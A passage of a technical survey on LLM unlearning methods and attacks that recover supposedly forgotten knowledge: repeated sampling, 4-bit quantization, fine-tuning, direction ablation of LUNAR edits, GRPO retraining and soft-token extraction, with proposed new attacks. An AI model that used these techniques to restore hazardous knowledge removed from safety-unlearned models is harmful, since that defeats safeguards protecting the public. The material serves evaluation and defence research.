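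Repeated sampling uncovers knowledge that NPO left behind, but much less than one would infer from NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745. NPO's excess over the retrained model is more informative, and it grows from 0.037 with one reply to 0.123 with 128. On a scale where the retrained model is at 0% and the original at 100%, NPO goes from 31% to 47%.

Guessing also affects their news-article test, where NPO goes from 0.23 to 0.94 and the original model reaches 0.97. One question asks which number replaced bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The correct answer, 669, appeared among 64 replies from NPO, but also among 64 replies from the retrained model, which had never read the article. Four-option tests are even worse suited to this measure, because a guesser who picks a letter at random eight times has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once. Guessing may therefore explain part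 of the rise in RMU's scores on WMDP-Bio that Reisizadeh and colleagues report.

A real attacker would also have to recognize the correct answer, which leak@k assumes they can do. In the example where the model answers correctly 2% of the time, only one of the 50 replies is correct on average. The assumption is realistic if the attacker can check each candidate, for instance by trying a password or dialing a telephone number. It's less realistic for a technical question with dozens of plausible answers.

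A company that hosts its own model can also partly defend it by lowering top-p, a common sampling setting that limits the choice of each token to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.2$ that group is often just the top token, and in the TOFU tests leakage stayed nearly constant however many replies were sampled. This doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can choose any setting.

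### Rounding the change away

Many people who download a model quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this routine step can undo unlearning. (The NPO paper is by a different Zhang.)

The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

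$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over a block of weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a block whose largest weight is 200 (real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter). With 4 bits, the step is 200/8 = 25. Say one weight was 30 in the original model and unlearning moved it to 33. Dividing by 25 gives 1.2 and 1.32, both of which round to 1, so both weights become 25 and the change has vanished. With 8 bits the step is 200/128, or about 1.56, and the two weights become 29.7 and 32.8. The change survives.

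Unlearning is usually designed to change a model's weights only slightly. Popular benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B, and a retain term limits the changes further. After 4-bit rounding, most weights of the unlearned model may therefore match those of the original.

This explanation is slightly simplified, because some weights cross a rounding boundary. A weight that moves from 36 to 39 crosses one, so rounding turns a change of 3 into a change of 25. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 3 will move 12% of them across one. Quantization thus erases the update for most weights and enlarges it for a few.

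Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of retain term. One kind trains the model on the retain set, and the other keeps its output probabilities there close to the original model's. For one of their tests the forget set was the Harry Potter novels. The verbatim score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and the retain score measures how well it answers questions about related material that it should still know:

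| Model | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 4-bit | Retain, full precision | Retain, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, trained on retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, probabilities kept close | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
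| NPO alone | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO, trained on retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, probabilities kept close | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Quantization brought models unlearned with three of the four methods that have a retain term most of the way back to the quantized original's level of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, across their tests, models unlearned with such methods kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when run at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed almost nothing, as expected from the step sizes. Two other 4-bit techniques, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave much the same results on news articles.

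The verbatim scores are unusually good evidence that the weights kept the text. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, and a model that wasn't trained on the novels can't continue them word for word by luck, as the retrained model's score of 13.6 confirms. Zhang and colleagues' question-answering test is weaker evidence, because the quantized retrained model scored 24.1 and the quantized original only 36.8.

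The retain scores support the explanation that unlearning makes small weight changes, which quantization rounds away. Quantization raised the retain score by more than 15 points in three of the models, so it reversed the side effects of unlearning along with the forgetting. The model unlearned with gradient ascent alone was already unusable and still scored zero on every measure after quantization, presumably because its weight changes were too large to round away.

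The quantization procedure is the same for every model, so by itself it is a standard attack. An attacker who knows how the model was trained can expect it to work when the developers used a low learning rate and a strong retain term, and when the model is quantized to 4 bits. Many users will quantize to 4 bits without intending an attack.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer parts of the network. It measures how strongly the forget loss depends on each component, such as an attention head, and updates only those above a cutoff, at learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.0002. After 4-bit quantization, the verbatim recall score of NPO trained on the retain set was 0.0 with SURE and 66.0 without it, but the retain score was also lower with SURE, at 43.2 instead of 53.2. In one gradient ascent model, SURE reduced the score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2 before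 any quantization. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

A model that withstands rounding may still fail against other attacks. Reisizadeh and colleagues included a SURE version of NPO in their news-article tests, and its leakage also rose as they sampled more replies. This is weak evidence against SURE, for the same reasons that leak@k is hard to interpret, but SURE was not designed to remove low-probability answers.

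### A steep way back

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, give a more general explanation of why small changes to the weights undo NPO. They start from the finding that fine-tuning an NPO version of Zephyr-7B for a single pass over as few as 20 forget-set examples made it produce harmful answers again. They argue that unlearning should aim for a flat region of the forget loss, where small weight changes in any direction have little effect on the loss, rather than a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply.

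Suppose a model's loss at distance $d$ from its minimum is $\frac{1}{2}ad^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Two models with $a = 100$ and $a = 1$ score equally well at the minimum, but a move of 0.2 raises the loss by 2 for the first and by only 0.02 for the second.

Fan and colleagues turn this into a game between the developer and an attacker who may shift the weights $\theta$ by some vector $\delta$ no longer than $\rho$:

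$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

where $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a small $\rho$, the attacker does best by moving straight up the gradient of the forget loss, which raises it by about $\rho$ times the gradient's length. The developer's forget loss then becomes

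$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2$$

This method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had invented to help models generalize to new data. Reducing the length of the gradient involves curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Fan and colleagues report that SAM and several other smoothing techniques made unlearned models more resistant to fine-tuning, on WMDP and on a benchmark of copyrighted text. They also report that smoothing helped against adversarial prompts.

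The account fits the quantization results. If an unlearned model's weights are close to the original's, but the forget loss is low for one model and high for the other, the loss must climb steeply somewhere on the short path between them. Quantization moves the weights most of the way along that path in one step. Fine-tuning could follow the same slope.

The claim that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum calls for caution. The benefit from smoothing shows that flatter solutions are harder to undo, but not that sharpness was the main reason the unsmoothed model was fragile, since SAM could also change how far training moves the weights. The approximation also covers only small shifts, and an attacker need not stay within $\rho$.

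The gradient of the NPO loss shrinks along with $W$, so where NPO has fully succeeded, the loss is nearly flat close to the model and becomes steeper only farther away. With a small $\beta$, the model may have to move a long way to reach that flat region. Training then stops because time runs out or because the retain term counteracts the forget loss, and the model ends at a point where the forget loss could still decrease.

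None of the attacks in this section exploits a feature unique to NPO, such as its comparison with the original model's probabilities. Nor do any target SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, specifically; Reisizadeh and colleagues tested it with the same repeated sampling they used on the other methods. Shankar and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, report that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts. NPO's better record than RMU under ablation and pruning may therefore partly reflect how little effort has gone into designing attacks for it.

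An attack that did so might start from the finding that the model's confidence returns after the first sensitive token. The attacker would force each of the 50 most likely opening tokens in turn, instead of sampling whole replies at random. The model would finish each reply greedily, and the attacker would look for continuations in which its confidence jumps. This would take 50 replies, as in the example above. It would find any answer whose first token ranks among the top 50 and whose remaining tokens NPO had not affected, and the jump in confidence might help the attacker distinguish the right answer from the other 49. The model can also be confident in fluent guesses, so a test would need a model retrained without the forget set for comparison.

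## Attacks on single-layer redirection and on methods built to resist recovery

Several newer unlearning methods address known problems with RMU and NPO. Some still redirect activations at one layer but replace RMU's random target with a more useful one. Others train the model to withstand fine-tuning, or try to remove information that an attacker could exploit. Researchers have tested few of these methods against an attack designed for their specific mechanism.

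### Redirecting activations to a refusal

An RMU model tends to produce gibberish on a forbidden topic, and an NPO model often makes up an answer. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that makes the model refuse coherently instead. They tested it partly on PISTOL, a synthetic dataset of 20 contracts between invented companies, with 20 questions about each. When they asked for the effective date of the contract between "Wnzatj SAS" and "Jzrcws SA", the NPO model gave a wrong date, while the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine it.

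LUNAR relies on the fact that chat models already decline some questions. The developer collects reference prompts that the original model declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. The unlearning vector is the difference between the average activation on these prompts and the average on the forget set:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{ref}}}\left[a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

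Here $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of reference prompts and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the output of one layer's feed-forward part in the original model. Training then moves each forget-set activation from $a_{\text{ref}}(x)$ to $a_{\text{ref}}(x) + \mathbf{r}$ and keeps retain-set activations where they were. (*TULIP* (2026) gives a more general form, in which a coefficient scales $\mathbf{r}$.) LUNAR adds the same vector to every forget-set activation, so the differences between those activations should remain, whereas RMU moves them all toward one point.

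The training changes only one matrix, the down-projection, which converts the activations of a layer's neurons into the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Shen and colleagues choose the layer by looking for replies that resemble the refusals they want and don't give an unrelated reason, such as the question being harmful.

They tested LUNAR against attackers with full access to the weights, and two of their attacks were method-aware. One skipped the layers that LUNAR had edited. The other, which they call the reverse direction attack, subtracted the exact vector $\mathbf{r}$ from the activations at those layers. To defend against layer skipping, they used a version of LUNAR that edits several layers, three in the case of Llama-2-7B. The table shows what share of the words in the correct answers appeared in the replies to forget-set questions:

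| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Skip the edited layers | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.115 |
| Subtract the exact vector | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| Paraphrase the question | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.025 |

None of the attacks recovered much. Shen and colleagues attribute most of the increase from layer skipping to incidental word matches and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Quantization probably did little because LUNAR makes large changes to a few weights. LUNAR's learning rate on Llama-2-7B was 0.01, compared with about 0.00002 for the gradient ascent and NPO models.

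The failure of the subtraction attack is more surprising, since ablating the vector that RMU injects had worked so well. Shen and colleagues suggest that training never reaches its target exactly, so subtracting $\mathbf{r}$ doesn't restore the original activations. Even a small error may prevent recovery, because answering a factual question requires precise activations, while a broad region of activations leads to refusal.

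### A weight change with only one direction

A red-teaming project in 2026 tested a single-layer version of LUNAR on Llama-2-7B, again with PISTOL. It compared the edited matrix with the original and found that their difference was close to rank one.

A matrix has rank one if it is the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers. For example, the column (2, 1) and the row (3, 0, 4) give a matrix with rows (6, 0, 8) and (3, 0, 4). Its output is always a multiple of (3, 0, 4). The input (1, 1) gives 3 times that row, and the input (1, −2) gives zero. The down-projection in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 × 4,096 entries, or about 45 million, but a rank-one change to it takes 15,104 numbers to describe.

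There is a mathematical reason to expect this result. Shen and colleagues show that a least-squares version of LUNAR's training problem has an exact solution. Let each row of $X$ be the input that the down-projection receives for one token, and let $W_0$ be the original matrix. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be a column with a 1 for every forget-set token and a 0 for every retain-set token. The outputs that LUNAR wants are then $XW_0 + \mathbf{m}\mathbf{r}^\top$. Leaving out a small term that Shen and colleagues add for numerical stability, the solution is

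$$W = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\left(XW_0 + \mathbf{m}\mathbf{r}^\top\right) = W_0 + \mathbf{p}\,\mathbf{r}^\top, \qquad \mathbf{p} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf{m}$$

The change $\mathbf{p}\,\mathbf{r}^\top$ has rank one. Training only approximates this solution, which would explain why the measured change was close to, but not exactly, rank one.

In the formula, the vector $\mathbf{p}$ is a linear regression that predicts, from a token's input to the matrix, whether the token belongs to the forget set. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, the edited layer computes the score $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{p}$, which should be near 1 for forget-set tokens and near 0 for others, and adds $\mathbf{r}$ multiplied by that score. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes a very similar mechanism, in which RMU detects a topic and then adds a vector.

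The project found the main direction with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Ablating the largest piece's direction from the layer's output restored correct answers to every forget-set question. This attack required the original weights, so an attacker could simply have restored the original matrix instead. But the result shows that nearly all of LUNAR's effect came from a single direction, and that the model could answer the questions without any activity along it.

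Ablation may have succeeded where subtraction failed because it doesn't depend on the score. Suppose imperfect training gives one token a score of 0.8 and another a score of 1.3. Subtracting $\mathbf{r}$ leaves −0.2 times the vector in the first activation and 0.3 times the vector in the second. Ablation removes everything along $\mathbf{r}$ in both cases. If so, Shen and colleagues' explanation for LUNAR's robustness applies mainly to their version of the attack. But they tested models with several edited layers, and the later project tested only single-layer edits, so the number of layers could also explain the difference in results.

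### Finding the layer without the original model

The project then tried to find the edit from the unlearned model alone. At each of the model's 32 layers, it took the average activation on forget-set questions that the model refused and subtracted the average activation on other questions that the model answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, where LUNAR had made its edit. The direction estimated there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the one found from the weights.

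Removing this direction at half strength brought back 45% of the answers. Higher strengths produced garbage, and lower ones produced plausible but wrong answers. Oddly, a nearly identical direction recovered less than half as much. A cosine of 0.988 corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees, so ablating the estimated direction at full strength would leave about 15% of the injected vector behind and remove some activity the model needs. That could matter a lot if the injected vector is large, but it doesn't explain why half strength worked best.

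A real attacker would also have to choose the strength without knowing the answers. They could easily spot garbage, but not a fluent reply with the wrong date. The 45% therefore probably slightly overestimates what such an attacker would recover, although one who knew a few of the answers could use them to choose the strength.

### Training around the edited layer

The project's remaining attack used a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. In this attack, the program rewarded replies whose words overlapped enough with the correct answer.

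Before this training, the LUNAR model answered correctly in about 5% of single replies. With 16 replies per question, at least one was correct for about 30% of questions, the kind of increase that leak@k measures. After five passes over the questions, single-reply accuracy rose to 60%.

Most of the weight changes were in layers before the edited one. The formula above suggests why this would work. The edited layer adds $\mathbf{r}$ in proportion to $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{p}$, and earlier layers determine $\mathbf{x}$. If those layers change $\mathbf{x}$ so that $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{p}$ is near zero, the edited layer behaves much as it did originally. The attacker didn't have to plan this, since the reward depended only on the final answers. The reinforcement learning attack is therefore mostly standard, although the project chose it because it believed training could find a way around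 an edit confined to one layer.

The reward depended on the true answers, so some of the 60% could be new learning. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, which limits how much it can teach, and few models would guess a random contract date. But a partial match could earn the reward, and questions with two possible answers are easy to guess. Giving the same training to a copy of Llama-2-7B that had never seen the contracts would be a useful control. Testing the model on forget-set questions left out of the training would also help.

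The initial figures are some evidence of real recovery. If every question had the same 5% chance of a correct reply, 16 replies would have produced a correct answer for about 56% of questions, not 30%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of questions. Training then raised single-reply accuracy to 60%, double the initial 30%, which suggests that reinforcing answers to some questions also made others accessible. Repeated sampling over the five passes could also explain part of the increase.

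These results may not carry over to real knowledge. Llama-2-7B learned the PISTOL contracts in one short round of fine-tuning, whereas facts about biology would have appeared in many forms throughout its training. Like repeated sampling, the attack also requires a way to check answers.

Both LUNAR's developers and an outsider have attacked it using knowledge of the method, and the outsider's attack worked on the single-layer version. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* considers a different risk, for LUNAR and other methods, that someone who sees only a model's outputs could discover which prompts its developer targeted. A consistent refusal on one narrow subject could be a clue to those prompts.

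### Redirection toward a concept

*Beyond Forgetting* introduces two other variants of redirection, Representational Addition (RAd) and Representational Ablation (RAb). Both use a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. The researchers find it by training a simple classifier to separate activations on prompts that differ in that concept. If $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original activation at the chosen layer, the targets on forget-set text are

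$$\text{RAd:}\;\; h_{\text{ref}} + c\,\mathbf{v} \qquad\qquad \text{RAb:}\;\; h_{\text{ref}} - c\,(h_{\text{ref}} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

RAd adds the same vector to every activation, while RAb removes some or all of each activation's component along that vector. Both were meant to test whether unlearning could also change a model's behavior in a chosen way. In Zephyr-7B, RAd with a truthfulness vector lowered the combined WMDP score for biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 28.2% and raised accuracy on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%. RAb with the same vector lowered the WMDP score only to 32.9%, and with a random vector it barely unlearned anything, leaving the score at 50.2%.

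The researchers say that they did not design RAd or RAb for robustness, which they test only in an appendix. No attack designed for either method appears to have been published outside their paper. Dang and colleagues' experiments with a variant of RMU, described earlier, suggest how known attacks might affect RAd. When RAd uses a random vector, its target has the same form as the variant's, which is the original activation plus one fixed vector. Ablation and pruning both recovered less from the variant than from standard RMU, but ablation still raised the variant's WMDP-Bio score to 50.4%, far above chance.

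A concept vector could make RAd easier to attack. RMU's vector is random, so an attacker has to estimate it from the unlearned model's activations on forbidden topics. An attacker who suspected that a RAd developer had used a truthfulness vector could train a similar classifier on ordinary true and false statements, without the original model or any hazardous text. Ablating the resulting direction would probably make the model less truthful.

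RAb would need a different attack. If $c = 1$, successful training leaves no component along $\mathbf{v}$ to ablate. The attacker would have to restore the missing component, whose size differs from token to token. Adding back a component of average size might recover some answers, but this seems harder than removing a vector that is the same for every token.

### Training against simulated attackers

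All the methods so far train the model to behave well with its current weights. TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), also trains it to behave well after an attacker has changed them. During training, TAR repeatedly makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, as an attacker would. It then measures how much the copy has relearned and adjusts the real model so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

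$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\ell_{\text{TR}}\left(A(\theta)\right)\right] + \lambda_r\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Each $A$ is a simulated attack, and $A(\theta)$ is the weights it produces. The loss $\ell_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model is good at hazardous text, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and the two values of $\lambda$ set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a fine-tuning run would take a lot of computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original weights.

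Sharpness-aware minimization, which Fan and colleagues applied to NPO, also trains the model to withstand changes to its weights, but only against a small step in the worst direction. TAR simulates fine-tuning runs of many steps, which should be closer to what an attacker does.

The TAR paper describes the method as the first to remain robust under its developers' red-teaming. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how much that result depended on the details of the attacks. They repeated fine-tuning attacks while varying details such as the training code, the learning-rate schedule and the random seed. An attacker can easily change any of these, and some of the changes were enough to defeat TAR's protection.

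The attack was still ordinary fine-tuning, so it was not tailored to TAR as ablation was to RMU. TAR's loss averages over the attacks that its developers simulate, so training directly rewards resistance only to those. The resulting weights may slow the simulated runs but let a slightly different run succeed. Testing against more runs of the same kind would not reveal this weakness.

Some attackers may not need to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that defenses in this line of work, such as TAR, assume that harmful behavior comes from new training, but the original model may already have the relevant knowledge. Using well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning, they raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure whether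 a model complies with harmful requests, so the result is better evidence about defenses that protect refusals than about whether unlearned knowledge survives.

The reworded questions described earlier recovered little from a TAR model. No published attack on TAR appears to use the structure of its loss beyond the choice of fine-tuning settings.

### Hiding the change in minor directions

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why fine-tuning reverses unlearning so quickly. They applied principal component analysis to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones for the rest.

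They then compared the activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after an attacker fine-tuned the model. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along the dominant directions. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less of the change along the minor ones. NPO and RMU showed the same pattern.

Their mathematical analysis treats the model as approximately linear around its starting weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along direction $k$ and the attacker trains for $T$ steps, the share of the change that the attacker reverses is about

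$$1 - \exp\left(-b\,\sigma_k^2\,T\right)$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. Suppose 30 steps reverse 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 30 steps would reverse only 3%, and the attacker would need about 3,000 steps to reach 95%. Intuitively, dominant directions carry features that many texts share, so related examples all push the model back the same way. Minor directions carry details of individual texts, and the updates from different examples mostly cancel.

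The theory is weaker for RMU. The proof that RMU's changes concentrate in the dominant directions assumes that its target vector contributes little compared with the largest variance, but RMU deliberately uses a long target vector in a random direction. The measurements for RMU support the claim better than the proof does.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from an activation before computing the unlearning loss, so lowering the loss requires changes in the remaining directions. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a method that makes the outputs of the feed-forward layers perpendicular to their original outputs. They also tested adding SAM, the smoothing technique described earlier, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the gradient before each weight update.

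To test these combinations, they unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. The attacker's training data should therefore not contain the answers to the test questions. On the cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, the results were:

| Method | Unlearned (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
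| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 87% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 76% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18% |

MCU alone hardly made RMU more robust on these questions. It helped much more when combined with CIR, though SAM sometimes worked better in its place. With RMU and CIR, MCU did better than SAM on the cybersecurity questions (43.3% after the attack, compared with 49.2% for SAM) but worse on the biology questions. With MLP Breaking and CIR, MCU did better on biology but worse on cybersecurity. On a third set of questions, about the dates of historical events, MCU did better than SAM in both combinations.

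The test sets were also small. A fifth of the 144 biology questions is about 29, so each question is worth 3.4 percentage points. MCU's advantage over MLP Breaking with CIR alone was 3.3 points on the biology data, or about one question. A control on the cybersecurity data provides stronger evidence. Removing the 32 most dominant directions gave a score of 31.6% after the attack, while removing 32 random ones gave 37.6%, almost the same as not using MCU. The advantage therefore seems to depend on which directions the method removes.

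Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack to target MCU. They assumed that the attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations on the known 80% of facts match the original's. On the remaining cybersecurity questions, this attack fully restored the score of a model unlearned with gradient ascent, from 25.2% to 58.6%. For a model unlearned with MLP Breaking and CIR, it raised the score from 19.1% to 35.8%, but when MCU was added, the score rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%.

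They describe this as a stricter test than ordinary fine-tuning because it directly targets the changes that MCU makes to the activations. Yet on these questions it recovered slightly less from the MCU model (28.7%) than ordinary fine-tuning did (31.6%). An attacker could tailor it further by removing the dominant directions from the matching loss, or by weighting all directions equally regardless of variance. These changes might not help much if the updates along minor directions do cancel between examples, but they would test the theory more directly.

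RMU with MCU has a more obvious possible weakness, because its loss still pushes every forget-set activation toward one fixed vector, which made ordinary RMU vulnerable to ablation. An attacker who can subtract that vector doesn't need to reverse the weight changes through fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning attacks and left adversarial prompts and quantization to future work.

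### Removing the link to the next token

*Forget What Comes Next* introduces PINT, a 2026 method. To repeat a text, a model needs some information about the next token in its final-layer activation at each position. PINT is therefore designed to make these activations statistically independent of the next tokens across the forget set, while a retain term keeps final-layer activations on other text close to their original values.

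It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares two kinds of similarity. For $n$ positions in the forget set, let $K_{ij}$ measure how similar the activations at positions $i$ and $j$ are, and let $L_{ij}$ be 1 if the next tokens there are the same and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}$$

where $\tilde{L}$ is $L$ after centering, which makes every row and column add up to zero. HSIC is high when positions with similar activations tend to have the same next token.

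In an example with four positions, two are followed by "florist" and two by "developer". Centering gives $\tilde{L}_{ij} = 0.5$ for pairs with the same token and −0.5 for the others. For simplicity, activations are either identical ($K_{ij} = 1$) or completely different ($K_{ij} = 0$). If the two "florist" positions share one activation and the two "developer" positions share another, HSIC is 8 × 0.5 / 16 = 0.25. If unlearning instead makes each "florist" position share an activation with a different "developer" position, and the two pairs have different activations, the positive and negative terms cancel and HSIC is zero. HSIC is also zero if all four activations are the same, which is roughly what RMU aims for. PINT can therefore reach its goal without giving every forbidden topic similar activations.

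This matters when the forget set and the retain set are closely related. In one experiment, a model learned the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people and then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance. RMU also reduced accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%.

PINT also comes with a theorem. Let EM be the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly, and let $\text{EM}_\perp$ be the share it would get right if the next token had nothing to do with the text so far. Then

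$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_\perp \le C_\theta\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

The factor $C_\theta$ measures how irregular the model's predictions are and is small when similar activations lead to the same prediction. In the experiments, lowering HSIC lowered the bound because $C_\theta$ never grew enough to cancel the effect.

The theorem establishes a stronger link between a loss and forgetting than RMU or NPO has, but it applies only to the unmodified model on the forget-set text. It doesn't limit what the model might reveal under different prompts, after changes to its activations, or after further training, and it doesn't imply that the facts have been removed from the weights.

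To look for hidden knowledge, the researchers trained linear probes on the retain set to predict the next token from each layer's activations, then applied them to forgotten TOFU answers. The probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method tested. PINT's training already rewards something close to this at the final layer, since HSIC can detect both linear and nonlinear dependence. The results from earlier layers are more informative because the loss doesn't measure dependence there.

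In another test, the researchers added random noise to some training examples, unlearned those examples, and checked the model's gradients for any remaining correlation with the noise. PINT left no detectable correlation while keeping 91% of the model's performance on ordinary text, compared with 63% for the best of the other methods. This is better evidence of removal than a low quiz score, although a model may store deliberately added noise differently from facts about biology.

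Nobody appears to have published an attack designed around PINT's loss. One could exploit a possible gap in the theorem, which is that HSIC can be small while a complicated pattern still connects activations to tokens. An attacker who knew part of the forgotten text could train a flexible, non-linear decoder on it and try the decoder on the rest. Fine-tuning is another natural test, since PINT's loss doesn't penalize a model for being only a few updates away from its old activations.

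## Whether a recovered score shows that knowledge survived

Most of the attacks so far add something to the unlearned model, such as a prefix or further training. If the score then rises, the model may have kept the knowledge, or the attack may have supplied it. The stronger the attack, the harder it is to tell which happened.

### Producing text that a model never saw

An attacker with full access to a model can add soft tokens, which are vectors that match no real token, to its input. The attacker chooses a question and the exact text to extract, then adjusts the soft tokens by gradient descent until the model produces that text. Researchers have used this attack to argue that unlearned models still contain what they were supposed to forget.

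Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the attack on models that had never seen TOFU's fictitious authors as well as on models that had. They counted how many soft tokens it took, on average, to extract an answer from Llama-2-7B:

| Version of the model | Soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 |
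| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 |
| Trained, then unlearned with gradient ascent | 3.34 |
| Trained, then unlearned with NPO | 3.11 |

The attack's results showed no statistically significant difference between any two versions of the model, including those produced by five more unlearning methods. The attack extracted the invented biographies about as easily from a model that had never learned them as from one that had, so its success can't be used to judge whether unlearning worked.

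They then extracted strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400, although some runs stalled and had to be restarted. A string of 150 characters drawn from 94 possibilities contains about 980 bits of information. A soft token in these models consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits, which is more than enough to hold the string. An ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries only about 15 bits.

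This result undermines Łucki and colleagues' reasoning that an attack that leaves the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge the weights preserved. Soft tokens leave the weights unchanged, yet they can make a model print a string that nobody had written before. The reasoning may still hold for a particular attack, depending on what the attacker optimized and what information was available.

### Teaching during the test

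Fine-tuning raises the same problem more obviously, since its purpose is to teach. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues tested for this effect in Phi-1.5, a small model that had no knowledge of TOFU to recover because it was released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

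They concluded that TOFU contains patterns that let a model answer questions about authors it was never trained on. The model may also have learned the question format, or how to spot a correct option from its wording. Because each author had ten questions, training on some of them could have helped with the others. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who saw this rise in an unlearned model could easily have mistaken it for recovery.

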